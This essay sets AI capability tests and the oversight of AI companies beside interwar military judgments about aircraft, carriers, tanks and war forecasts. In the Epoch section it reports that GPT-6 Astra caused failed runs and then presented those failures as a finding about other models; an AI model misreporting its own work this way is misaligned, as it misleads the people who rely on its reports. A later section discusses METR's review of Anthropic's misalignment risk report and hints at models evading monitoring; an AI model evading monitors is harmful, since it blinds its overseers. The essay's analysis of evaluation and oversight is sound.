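A timing trial measures how AI helps a person, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work alone. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains why the group did not trust existing tests. OpenAI had spent heavily on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the effect on the economy remained small.

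Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test of October 2026. Six models each received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the standard it applies to its own staff.

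Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have earned the easier points, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

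Such a mistake does more harm than a blank page, because a manager who reads only the polished summary may believe it. A programmer can check code by running it, but finding a flaw in an experiment's design may take almost as long as doing the experiment.

Epoch also removed a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and the leaders had earned full marks on it, their average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The difference is small here, but if a test drops every task AI has mastered, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. To measure progress in automation, forecasters therefore need to count the dropped tasks too.

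A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An employer choosing between them on the index would have missed this difference. The gap could be different in another office, because the test used few tasks, one organization's standards and single attempts.

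The best score had risen from 65% to 82% in a month, if the two rounds are comparable. AI performance on paid freelance work has also risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional did. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, roughly double the 8.3% of Opus 4.8. Part of the increase came from better scaffolding, the software around the newer models. Anyone still relying on the 2.5% figure a year later would underestimate the best agents about sixfold, but 15.8% doesn't show that AI can replace freelancers, since the best agent still falls short of the professional's work on about five projects in six.

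### Extrapolated horizons and company records

On 21 November, the technology writer Naam (2026) made a more sweeping comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He took the time horizons at an 80% success rate that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmarks and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies.

The benchmark trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Those ratios compare each company with the best model on the extrapolated trend. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The ratios for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's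 internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

He blames the kind of task that benchmarks use. Testers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out messy ones. He credits METR with recognizing this and working on better tests.

Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the estimates. The 26.7 hours is converted from another measure, and METR did not observe any model at that length. But even a third of that length would be 44 times OpenAI's figure.

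Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Naam complains, Anthropic has not released comparable figures. A lead might explain part of the difference between the extrapolated frontier and the other companies' records. But it cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare estimates and records for the same models.

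The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some requests in a company's records may be ones that nobody could complete, because the instructions are unclear or the idea does not work. These requests put a ceiling on the success rate however short the task is. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to such a ceiling. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on tasks that can be done, and add impossible ones at every length:

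| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None, however short the task |

The model's ability is the same in every row. If 19% of requests were impossible, its 80% horizon would fall by 95% and its 50% horizon by less than half. Employees may also give a model more impossible tasks than they would give a colleague, because trying takes almost no effort.

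Impossible requests could therefore explain much of Naam's gap, but his point would still stand that a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours is a poor guide to how a model will handle an ordinary request. The companies could test this explanation by publishing their 50% horizons and having skilled staff attempt a random sample of the same requests without AI. Most of the gap would come from the requests if the staff also failed on about a fifth of them, and from the models if the staff succeeded on nearly all.

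## How service and company interests shape the judgment

Only OpenAI and Google have the records to run that check, and the result would affect what customers and investors think of their products. The armed services were in a similar position between the wars. The officers who knew most about a new weapon usually belonged to a service that would gain or lose money, ships or independence depending on how the weapon was judged.

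A conclusion that serves an organization's interests can still be right, but outsiders can learn less from it. If a navy would have reported that battleships were safe whatever its tests found, its report is not evidence either way. Scholars have tried for some forty years to explain when military services adopt new weapons and ideas, and they disagree about whether the pressure has to come from outside the service.

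### Rival explanations

Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, sorts the main explanations by whether the pressure for change comes from civilians, other services, rival branches within one service, or the service's own culture.

*The Sources of Military Doctrine*, by the political scientist Posen, compares France, Britain and Germany between the wars and gives most weight to outside pressure. Large organizations tend to stick to routine, so a service left alone usually carries on as before. When a foreign threat grows, politicians look harder at the service and push it to change, often with the help of a maverick officer who has the expertise they lack. British air defence fits this well. Mallinson notes in The Spectator that the RAF formed Fighter Command only in 1936 and that the job of creating it went "almost by default" to Dowding, one of the few senior officers who doubted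 the bomber doctrine.

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1994) instead looks for the source of change inside the service. He argues that in peacetime, respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win the next war and then create a career path for younger officers who take it up. Change therefore takes about as long as those younger officers need to reach high rank. In wartime, a service may also need a new measure of success, because the old one can show progress while the campaign is failing.

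Rosen doubts that civilians can do the job. *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation* (Sloan, 1994) recounts Rosen's example of President Lyndon Johnson, who by 1967 disliked how the military was fighting in Vietnam but did not know what he wanted instead. Johnson could only ask the chiefs for "imaginative ideas". Rosen also thinks mavericks tend to harm their own cause. He cites Henry Arnold, who led the Army's air forces in the Second World War, as saying that Mitchell had stiffened resistance to air power in the War Department.

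In *Imagining War*, Kier (1999) argues that a service's culture determines how its officers respond to limits that politicians set. When France cut compulsory service to one year in 1928, for example, French officers concluded that such briefly trained men could fight only a slow, tightly controlled battle. Officers with other beliefs might have looked for a different way to use them. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, disagrees and blames the French and British armies for carrying out their doctrine badly, not the doctrine itself.

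Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, who edited a comparative history of interwar innovation in 1996, doubt single-cause explanations. In their account, services did better when they had a specific problem to solve, such as a particular enemy in a particular place, and when they tested their ideas honestly.

In 1997, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School published the best-known theory of how established companies fail. His main example was computer disk drives. Companies that made large drives listened to their best customers, who had no use for smaller drives that held less. New companies sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them, and eventually took the older companies' customers too. Christensen advised established companies to give such a product to a small, separate unit for which modest early sales would be enough.

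These writers mostly try to explain why organizations fail to change, but Kendrick Kuo's dissertation *Military Magic* examines when change makes a service worse. He finds the danger greatest when a country's commitments grow while its military budget shrinks. Senior officers then gamble on a radically new capability and fund it by giving up older ones, which the troops have to relearn in battle.

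One of Kuo's cases is the British Army. Tuck (2023) summarizes the argument that its interwar doctrine was radical, although many people remember the Army as too conservative about tanks. The doctrine relied too heavily on tanks and too little on infantry and artillery working with them, and the Army suffered for this in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Tuck adds that Posen himself warned against valuing innovation for its own sake.

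Each explanation has at least one awkward interwar case:

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians and foreign threats force change | Services change little until a threat grows | The US Navy did much of its early carrier work in the 1920s, with no urgent threat |
| Senior officers create new careers | Change is slow and comes from within | Britain built a working radar defence in five years, with civilian scientists doing much of the work |
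| Culture shapes how officers respond to limits | Officers of one army see the same options | Prételat, a French general, predicted how fast the Germans could cross the Meuse |
| A specific problem sharpens judgment | The army with the clearest enemy prepares best | The French Army knew that it would fight Germany, and roughly where |
| Established organizations neglect weapons that start out worse | A separate organization does better with them | British carriers fell behind after a separate air force took over their aircraft |
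| Overstretched services gamble | Poor services with large commitments give up proven weapons | The US Navy planned a Pacific war on small budgets but kept its battleships |

One contrary case does not refute a claim about tendencies, and some of the writers have replies to it. Rosen, for example, treats new technology separately. According to Sloan, he argues that officers facing technical uncertainty turn to outsiders for solutions, which fits the case of radar well.

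The bomber is a harder case for Rosen's theory. The RAF had a new idea of how to win wars and a career path for officers who believed in it. Mallinson writes that few officers won promotion without embracing the doctrine. The RAF therefore met Rosen's conditions for successful innovation, but in 1941 its bombers usually could not find their targets. His theory helps explain how a service commits to a new weapon, but it does not show whether the service has chosen the right one.

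### Naval aircraft in Britain and the United States

The treatment of naval aircraft is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Britain created the RAF in April 1918 and gave it the Royal Navy's aircraft and airmen. A later agreement allowed most of the pilots to be naval officers, but the Air Ministry still controlled which aircraft the country bought. The government decided to return carrier aircraft to the Navy in 1937, but the transfer did not take effect until May 1939.

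This alarmed the US Navy, because Mitchell wanted a single American air service on the British model. In April 1925 the Navy's intelligence office prepared a file for officers to use with newspaper editors, magazine owners and Rotary clubs. Horwood and Price quote its description of the RAF as "a service of no traditions and no accomplishments". Late that year President Coolidge's board on the question, chaired by the banker Dwight Morrow, advised him to leave the Army and Navy air arms in their own services. Congress followed that advice in 1926 and also required every aircraft carrier to be commanded by an aviator.

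This rule changed the career prospects of ambitious officers. Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War, learned to fly at 48 and went on to command *Lexington*. In Britain, van Tol writes, an officer who wanted to fly joined the RAF, where promotion depended on belief in strategic bombing and those who flew over the sea seldom rose quickly. Officers in the Royal Navy had better routes to the top than aviation.

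Moffett's position mattered as much as the rule. He ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until he died in an airship crash in 1933, long enough to protect junior officers whose early experiments might fail. The bureau had its own money for unglamorous equipment such as engine starters and the gear that stops a landing aircraft, so these did not have to compete with battleships for funds every year. Moffett also courted members of Congress and the press, and supported popular films about naval flying. British admirals had to take their requests to the Air Ministry, which consistently opposed putting more aircraft on carriers because the money would have come from the same budget as its bombers.

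Rosen's explanation fits this comparison best. Both navies had seen what aircraft could do at sea, but the one that offered its pilots career prospects made better use of aircraft. Japan also left naval aircraft under its navy's control and built a formidable carrier force.

The navies differed in other ways, though. The Royal Navy was stuck with early carriers that it could not afford to replace, and American aircraft makers were stronger than British ones. Van Tol doubts that the British could have overcome these obstacles even if they had grasped the idea of carriers as a striking force. The Royal Navy also had no equivalent of the Newport war games in which to discover that idea. Because of these differences, comparing the three navies cannot show how much harm RAF control did by itself.

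The comparison also shows a weakness in Christensen's advice to give disruptive work to a separate organization. The RAF was independent of the battleship admirals, but it put bombers ahead of carrier aircraft. The American arrangement was closer to a protected unit inside the old organization.

It also complicates Posen's case for civilian intervention, because civilians intervened in both countries, and the results depended more on what they ordered than on whether they intervened. The British government took away the Royal Navy's aircraft, whereas Congress made sure that naval pilots could command ships.

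The contest over interests continued after the carriers won. Sloan describes a 1970 study of innovation by Ronald Kurth, a naval officer, who found that officers were often more loyal to their own branch than to the Navy as a whole. At lower levels, the Navy's goal of "keeping the peace" could become "keeping the carriers".

### The General Board's report of 1925

In 1925, while the House of Representatives was investigating military aviation, the Navy's General Board sent the president a report on aircraft and battleships, which Time excerpted at length. The Board, seven admirals and a Marine general, called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet" and said that taking aviation away from the Navy would be "most injurious".

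Both conclusions suited the Navy. Its aircraft would have been easier to give away if the Board had said they mattered little at sea, and its battleships would have been at risk if the Board had said aircraft mattered more.

Some of the Board's reasoning was good, and it was right about bombing from high altitude. A bomb dropped from 12,000 feet takes 28 seconds to fall, and in that time a ship making 21 knots moves almost 1,000 feet, well over its own length. The bomb-aimer therefore has to guess where the ship will be. An error of half a degree in the sight shifts the point of impact by another 100 feet. In British trials against the old battleship *Agamemnon*, airmen dropped 114 bombs from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet and never hit the ship.

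But the Board judged favourable and unfavourable tests by different standards. When bombers sank the *Ostfriesland* and two old American battleships, the Board listed everything that had made the task easy, including fine weather, practice runs and stationary ships. It also reported that anti-aircraft gunners had hit a cloth sleeve towed at 4,500 feet in 75% of trials, and noted that the sleeve was smaller than a bomber, which makes the shooting more impressive. Time's account does not mention anything that made the gunners' task easier, although a towed sleeve does not dodge or drop bombs and the gunners knew that it was coming.

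*On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on why American officials overrate new weapons, describes this habit as motivated reasoning. People ask "Can I believe this?" of evidence they like and "Must I believe this?" of evidence they dislike, and they may do so sincerely. The Board could reach the answer that suited the Navy without inventing anything, because it could cite real tests and find real faults in the others.

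A reader can allow for a navy's interests without deciding whether its admirals were honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks aircraft are equally likely to be weak or strong against battleships. A navy that wants to keep its battleships will call aircraft weak 95% of the time if they are weak and 60% of the time if they are strong.

| What the navy reports | Chance if aircraft are weak | Chance if aircraft are strong | What the reader should now believe |
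|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft are weak | 95% | 60% | 61% likely to be weak |
| Aircraft are strong | 5% | 40% | 89% likely to be strong |

A report that fits the navy's interest moves the reader from 50% to only 61%, while one that goes against it moves the reader to 89%. The pattern would reverse for an air force that wanted the battleships' money, and its praise for aircraft would deserve less weight.

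### The case for the Navy, and the campaigners' interests

Horwood and Price call the US Navy an "exemplary learning organisation" whose opponents caricatured it. Their best evidence is Sims's testimony to a House committee in February 1921. He thought a fleet could block an attack by destroyers but not one by torpedo planes coming from several sides at once, a tactic that became standard in the Second World War. He wanted to convert six unfinished battleships into carriers. When a congressman asked whether most officers shared his views, he answered that the Naval War College would first run a war game between a carrier fleet and a battleship fleet under agreed rules.

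Mitchell was less interested in such tests. He wrote that developing air power meant working out what was going to happen, "not too much what has happened". That is reasonable advice about a new weapon, but it made his claims hard to check. Horwood and Price find the same attitude at the RAF's staff college, which they compare to a monastery because it taught a fixed doctrine and took little interest in whether the technology could carry it out. Mitchell also had a stake in the outcome, since an independent air force would have given airmen like him their own budget and command.

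Horwood and Price make a strong case about Newport but a weaker one about the whole Navy. They rely heavily on the college's files and concede that Sims did not speak for the service. Four years after he testified, the General Board still called the battleship the final arbiter at sea. Sims's evidence at Mitchell's court-martial did not help the Navy.

Mitchell's campaign was useful even though he exaggerated. According to van Tol, it forced naval aviators to prove what they could do and drew attention to the question of what aircraft were for. Interested parties can produce good evidence when each can test the other's claims.

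### Interests that favour hype

A service's interests can lead it to hype a new technology as easily as to deny its importance, though people who worry about conservative admirals tend to focus on denial. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes why an official who runs a weapons programme has good reason to play down its problems: the programme cannot prove itself if someone cancels it early. Critics call this strategic misrepresentation when the official knows better, but outsiders usually cannot tell, and the effect on the budget is the same either way.

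The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which uses electromagnetic force to fire shells. An official in its research office had called the weapon a "revolutionary leap". The gun fired shells at more than five times the speed of sound, but the barrels wore out quickly, few ships could supply enough power, and the Navy gave up in 2021. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made a stronger claim about missile defence, arguing that the goal was so desirable that the country "can and will" solve any problems.

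Doubters can also be wrong. In 1977 government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not formally shown that they needed it, though most of them could not have known how they would use it until it existed. Distrusting all enthusiastic officials because of cases like the rail gun would have meant cancelling GPS too.

Some military AI has already proved overconfident. In one Pentagon experiment, developers used pictures of a single missile, seen at an angle, to train a program to find missiles. When testers gave it several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. A contractor could mislead a buyer by quoting only the score from the original conditions, even if that score was accurate.

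### What carriers can teach about military AI

In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, draws three main lessons from the carrier story. First, the Navy had a definite opponent and ocean to plan for, so its experiments answered real questions. Second, Moffett knew how to work the bureaucracy and gave aviators a route to high command. Third, luck mattered, since the Navy might not have had a Moffett, and the loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor left it with little choice but to rely on carriers.

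Daniels also contrasts the Americans with a Japanese naval hierarchy that he says failed to see the carrier's value. Japan's use of six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor is hard to reconcile with that claim. Both navies still valued battleships highly, and American shipbuilding explains more of the later difference between them than Daniels acknowledges.

He is more persuasive about where the comparison fails. A carrier is one kind of ship in one service, and people could see it replace the battleship. AI is a large set of techniques for many tasks, from navigation to reading documents, and a program that works in one setting may fail in another. An armed service therefore cannot settle what AI is worth with one series of exercises. It would have to test each use separately, under conditions close to those of war.

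Private companies, rather than the Pentagon, lead the development of AI. In the 1920s the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics also bought aircraft from private firms, but the Navy could judge them with its own test pilots, ships and war games. A military that buys an AI model depends much more on what the seller knows about it.

### When a company judges its own model

AI companies build, test and sell their models, and they write the rules for which results should worry them. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" cyber capability that it applied to its Astra models, and it decides what that rating requires.

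A company has conflicting interests in how its models are rated. A finding that a model is safe lets the company sell it. A finding that a model has alarming abilities may delay its release and bring in regulators, but it also shows customers and investors that the model is powerful. A high capability rating is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if it only hurt the company. For the Astra models, AISI ran its own test and supported the rating, so outsiders do not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

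Claims that a model will behave well are harder to check from outside. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR published a review of this claim on 20 October 2026.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

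Both organizations rated the risk low, but why it was low matters more than their agreement. If good training kept it low, it might stay low in the next model, but if the cause was the model's limited ability, the conclusion will fail as models improve, just as the 1921 case against the bomber failed when aircraft improved.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such material, since details of how a model evades monitoring could help people misuse it. But outsiders who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR has interests of its own. It exists to look for such dangers, which could lead it to overstate them, but it depends on companies for access, which could lead it to understate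 them. These opposing interests are some reason to take its mixed verdict seriously.

Outside review also depends on staff being willing to talk to the reviewers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

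The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while giving a reviewer something it needed. The Army's 1925 case against Mitchell was similar in that the Army tried him for how he had attacked his superiors after an airship crash, so the guilty verdict did not settle what aircraft could do. Whoever is right about OpenAI, outsiders should now infer less from its employees' silence. If staff think that speaking to a reviewer could get them fired, few complaints will reach the reviewer whether the company's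 safety work is good or bad.

In Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), Kuo called for a dialogue between civilians and officers on such questions, saying, "We cannot outsource those answers to the military." Some members of the US Congress want to do something similar with AI companies. According to the publication Transformer, they had produced three main proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

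The proposals differ in how much the government would see and decide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where, without needing an invitation, they could examine unreleased models and the kind of evidence Anthropic left out of its public report.

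Access would not solve everything. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as models took to get from AISI's small network to its hardest one. The choice of department also matters, because the Commerce Department promotes American industry and so has a stake in how American models compare with foreign ones. The Air Ministry had a similar conflict when it judged the Royal Navy's requests for aircraft, because it was also responsible for the bombers that competed with them for money.

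## Interwar forecasters and how they scored

Some officers and journalists published forecasts under their own names, so readers can check each claim separately. This matters because a forecaster who gets one thing spectacularly right tends to get credit for everything else he wrote. A checkable claim needs an event, the conditions under which it will happen and a date. Interwar forecasters usually named the event, often gave the conditions and seldom gave a date.

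### Carriers against battleships

In September 1919 the retired American admiral Bradley Fiske lectured on torpedo planes at the Naval War College. According to Horwood and Price, he discussed a claim in an intelligence bulletin that one British carrier with 12 or 15 such planes should be a match for a division of battleships. Fiske thought this exaggerated, but he suggested that two British carriers might be "prototypes of the battleship of the future". Carriers took over that role a little more than twenty years later. Fiske deserves only modest credit, because he said "might" and gave no date, so his forecast could not have been proved wrong.

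William Sims, the college's president, went further in his testimony of February 1921, saying the carrier might become a stronger capital ship than the battleship. He argued that a carrier was faster, so it could stay out of range of a battleship's guns while its aircraft attacked with torpedoes. He also said that the Navy lacked planes that could carry heavy weapons from a deck, and that torpedoes dropped from the air tended to break when they hit the water. Sims thought American engineers could solve both problems, and anyone could check his forecast against their progress.

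Two days after the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, Billy Mitchell (1925), in *Statement of William Mitchell Concerning the Recent Air Accidents*, called the battleship "a useless element" in American defence. He also called the Navy's two new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, "practically obsolete before they are completed", and thought that airships carrying aeroplanes might do away with carriers at sea. Both carriers fought in 1942. The Navy built two airships that carried aeroplanes, and lost them in bad weather in 1933 and 1935.

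One sceptic argued that aircraft had too short a range to defeat sea power, but saw carriers as the remedy (U.S. Naval Institute, 1925). Another dismissed as "mere prophecy" the claim that aircraft and submarines would drive every surface ship from the sea (U.S. Naval Institute, 1926). He was right to dismiss it, since navies still use surface ships, but he was defending the battleship, which lost its dominance within twenty years.

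The most carefully argued forecast came from a 1928 article, also for the U.S. Naval Institute. It argued that navies had always adopted the weapon with the longest range. An aircraft could deliver a bomb at up to 200,000 yards, while a battleship's guns reached about 30,000. A ship with fifty bombers might therefore cripple a battleship before the battleship could fire, and each side's first target should be the other's flight decks. The battles of 1942 supported this forecast. But the article, like the Newport staff in 1925, preferred small carriers to large ones. It said that ships like *Lexington* "will not and should not be duplicated, ever", but the US Navy commissioned the larger *Midway* in 1945.

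Two years later another U.S. Naval Institute author called carriers the "solar plexus" of an attacking fleet and said the fleet would have to retire if it lost them, as the Japanese did at Midway. Yet he wanted the attacking fleet to leave its bombers and torpedo planes behind, fill its carriers with fighters and win by gunfire.

### Forecasts of a war with Japan

Mitchell's best-known forecast comes from a report he wrote in 1924 after touring the Pacific. American Heritage's *Billy Mitchell's Prophecy* (2025) prints the passage, in which Japanese aircraft attack Ford Island, in Pearl Harbor, at 7:30 a.m. The real attack began at 7:55 a.m. on 7 December 1941.

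The rest of Mitchell's plan was very different from the 1941 attack. He had Japan sending sixty crated fighters to the island of Niihau on ten submarines and a hundred bombers to Midway on two transports. Crews would assemble the aircraft on shore, and the bombers would fly eleven hours to join the fighters. Japan's goal would be to seize Hawaii. In 1941, Japan launched its aircraft from six carriers and landed no troops. Mitchell's seven targets included the Navy's fuel tanks and submarine base but no warships, whereas the Japanese wrecked the battleships and left the tanks and submarine base alone. A year after the report, Mitchell wrote that the Hawaiian Islands were "not a vital area" and that an attack from Asia would come by way of Alaska.

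In 1925 the British naval journalist Hector Bywater published *The Great Pacific War*, a novel in which Japan starts a war by surprise in 1931 and loses it in 1933. According to a press summary, *The Pacific War 1925 Article* (1925), Japan first blocks the Panama Canal, then destroys the American squadron in Asia and takes the Philippines. The Americans fight back across the Pacific, capturing Truk and other islands, and win a battle between the main fleets near Yap.

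Bywater got the outline of the war right, including the island advance, which a reviewer quoted in Old Magazine Articles' *A review of The Great Pacific War* thought highly improbable. Isegoria's *The Great Pacific War* notes that he also had Japan attack the Aleutians as a diversion. But Japan never attacked the canal, the Americans bypassed Truk, and carriers filled most of the role he gave to battleships. His war also began ten years before Pearl Harbor, as Wetherall (2006) notes in *The Great Pacific War*.

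Forecasts can also influence the people they describe. SF Encyclopedia's *Bywater, Hector Charles* reports that Bywater's biographer, William Honan, suggested Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had read the novel. If so, the resemblance is weaker evidence of foresight. Yamamoto had other sources, though. American Heritage's *Early Warning* describes a 1936 study by Japan's naval college that recommended opening a war with a surprise attack if the American fleet was at Pearl Harbor.

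The U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941) was the most accurate forecast. General Frederick Martin of the Army and Admiral Patrick Bellinger of the Navy signed it in Hawaii on 31 March, eight months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They thought Japan might strike before declaring war, and that the "most likely and dangerous" form of attack on Oahu was from the air, launched from carriers within 300 miles. They also thought a dawn attack would probably achieve complete surprise and meet a slow response from the defending fighters.

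Martin and Bellinger also explained why patrols would not prevent a dawn carrier attack. A carrier making 25 knots covers 300 miles in a twelve-hour night, so to find one the evening before a dawn launch from 300 miles away, crews had to search about 600 miles out. A circle of that radius is about 3,770 miles around. If each plane could watch a strip 30 miles wide on the way out and another on the way back, a full search would take about 63 planes every day. Martin and Bellinger estimated that only about half the aircraft present were fit to fly at any time, so crews could keep up full patrols only briefly, when intelligence gave a narrow date for an attack. They were wrong to expect a full day to find and attack the carriers, which escaped.

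Senior officials agreed with them at the time. On 24 January the Secretary of the Navy had ranked bombing from the air first among the dangers to Pearl Harbor, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. But by late 1941 sabotage worried commanders far more than a carrier raid, according to the Army's official history, reproduced by ibiblio. Army aircraft stood wing to wing on the airfields, which made them easy to guard but also easy to bomb. Neither commander in Hawaii had thought such a raid likely, because American naval strength made it so dangerous for the Japanese, according to the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*. A correct forecast had reached the right people, but it gave no date, and their plans no longer accounted for the danger when the attack came.

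### Douhet's arithmetic

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921, with a more extreme second edition in 1927) that nothing could stop bombers, that armies would remain stuck in trenches, and that people under bombing would force their government to give in. In "The War of 19—", published after his death in 1930, Germany defeats France and Belgium in about 36 hours with 1,500 aircraft.

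Anyone could have found the flaw in Douhet's figures without a war. He claimed that a 100-kilogram bomb destroyed everything in a circle 50 metres across. A target 500 metres across has 100 times that area, so he needed 100 bombs, or 10 tons. He assumed that no bomb would miss, fail to explode or overlap another. Meilinger, in *Paths of Heaven*, applies the same figures to London, which had about 1,000 times the area of that target, and gets 10,000 tons of explosive and 5,000 aircraft. Adding the gas that Douhet also wanted, escorts and losses brings the force to nearly 20,000 aircraft for one city, whereas in the story 1,500 aircraft destroy more than two dozen cities.

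Meilinger largely excuses Douhet's mistake about panic, because the little evidence available in the 1920s supported his view. In 1925 Basil Liddell Hart described families from Hull spending night after night in the fields during the German raids of the First World War. Douhet's dismissal of air defence is harder to excuse, because by 1917 the British had linked their observers, headquarters and airfields by telephone.

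Douhet was right that armies and navies would need control of the air above them. In August 1914 he had also predicted a long, costly war that Germany and its allies would lose. Meilinger thinks Douhet's theory of bombing has become more accurate as aircraft have improved, and cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. If so, the theory started to come true about seventy years after Douhet proposed it, too late to help anyone choosing aircraft in the 1930s.

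Douhet also made his own forecasting record look better than it was. He quoted at length from a 1910 article in which he had foreseen the dominance of the aeroplane, but another article he wrote that year mainly described aircraft as useful for scouting and in battle.

### Fuller, Liddell Hart and de Gaulle on tanks

J. F. C. Fuller drew up a plan in 1918 for fast tanks to drive through the German front and attack the headquarters behind it. He argued in a 1919 prize essay that tanks could replace infantry and cavalry. In May 1940 German tanks did something similar to his 1918 plan, cutting through to the Channel faster than French commanders could respond. But only ten of the roughly 135 German divisions in the west were armoured, and every army still needed large numbers of infantry in 1945.

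Liddell Hart took up similar ideas in the 1920s but later lost some of his confidence in tanks, and by 1939 he thought a German breakthrough in France unlikely. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), argues that Liddell Hart later played down this mistake and exaggerated his influence on the Germans. The English edition of Heinz Guderian's postwar memoirs includes a passage crediting Liddell Hart, which Guderian added at Liddell Hart's suggestion. The German edition does not contain it. The historian Azar Gat has since found that German officers attentively read British writers on tanks, including Liddell Hart, which strengthens the claim of influence.

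Charles de Gaulle, then a French Army officer, called in 1934 for armoured divisions manned by 100,000 professional soldiers. He was right about the divisions, but he said little about aircraft, and the Germans showed that conscripts could man such divisions. Tying armoured divisions to a professional army also hurt his case, because many French politicians distrusted a professional army.

### The scores

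| Forecaster | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiske, 1919 | Carriers might be the battleships of the future | They were by 1942 | Right, but hedged and undated |
| Sims, 1921 | A fleet without strong aviation would lose to one that had it | No navy had enough aviation to show this until about 1940 | Right, about 20 years ahead |
| Mitchell, 1924 | Japan would open a war with a morning air attack on Oahu | It did in 1941 | Right |
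| Mitchell, 1924 | The aircraft would come by submarine and transport, to help seize Hawaii | They came from carriers, and nobody landed | Wrong |
| Mitchell, 1925 | Battleships were already useless | They lost the leading role in 1941–42 but still bombarded shores in 1945 | Over 15 years early, and exaggerated |
| Mitchell, 1925 | *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would be obsolete on completion | Both fought in 1942 | Wrong |
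| Bywater, 1925 | Japan would attack by surprise in 1931, take the Philippines and lose to an advance across the islands | This happened in 1941–45 | Right, 10 years early |
| Bywater, 1925 | Japan would block the Panama Canal, and battleships would decide the war | Neither happened | Wrong |
| Douhet, 1921–30 | Control of the air would be essential | It was in most major campaigns | Right |
| Douhet, 1921–30 | Nothing could stop bombers, and people would soon give in | Defences worked, and civilians endured years of bombing | Wrong |
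| Fuller, 1918–19 | Fast tanks could break through and disable the command | They did in 1940 | Right, about 20 years ahead |
| Fuller, 1919 | Tanks could replace infantry | They did not | Wrong |
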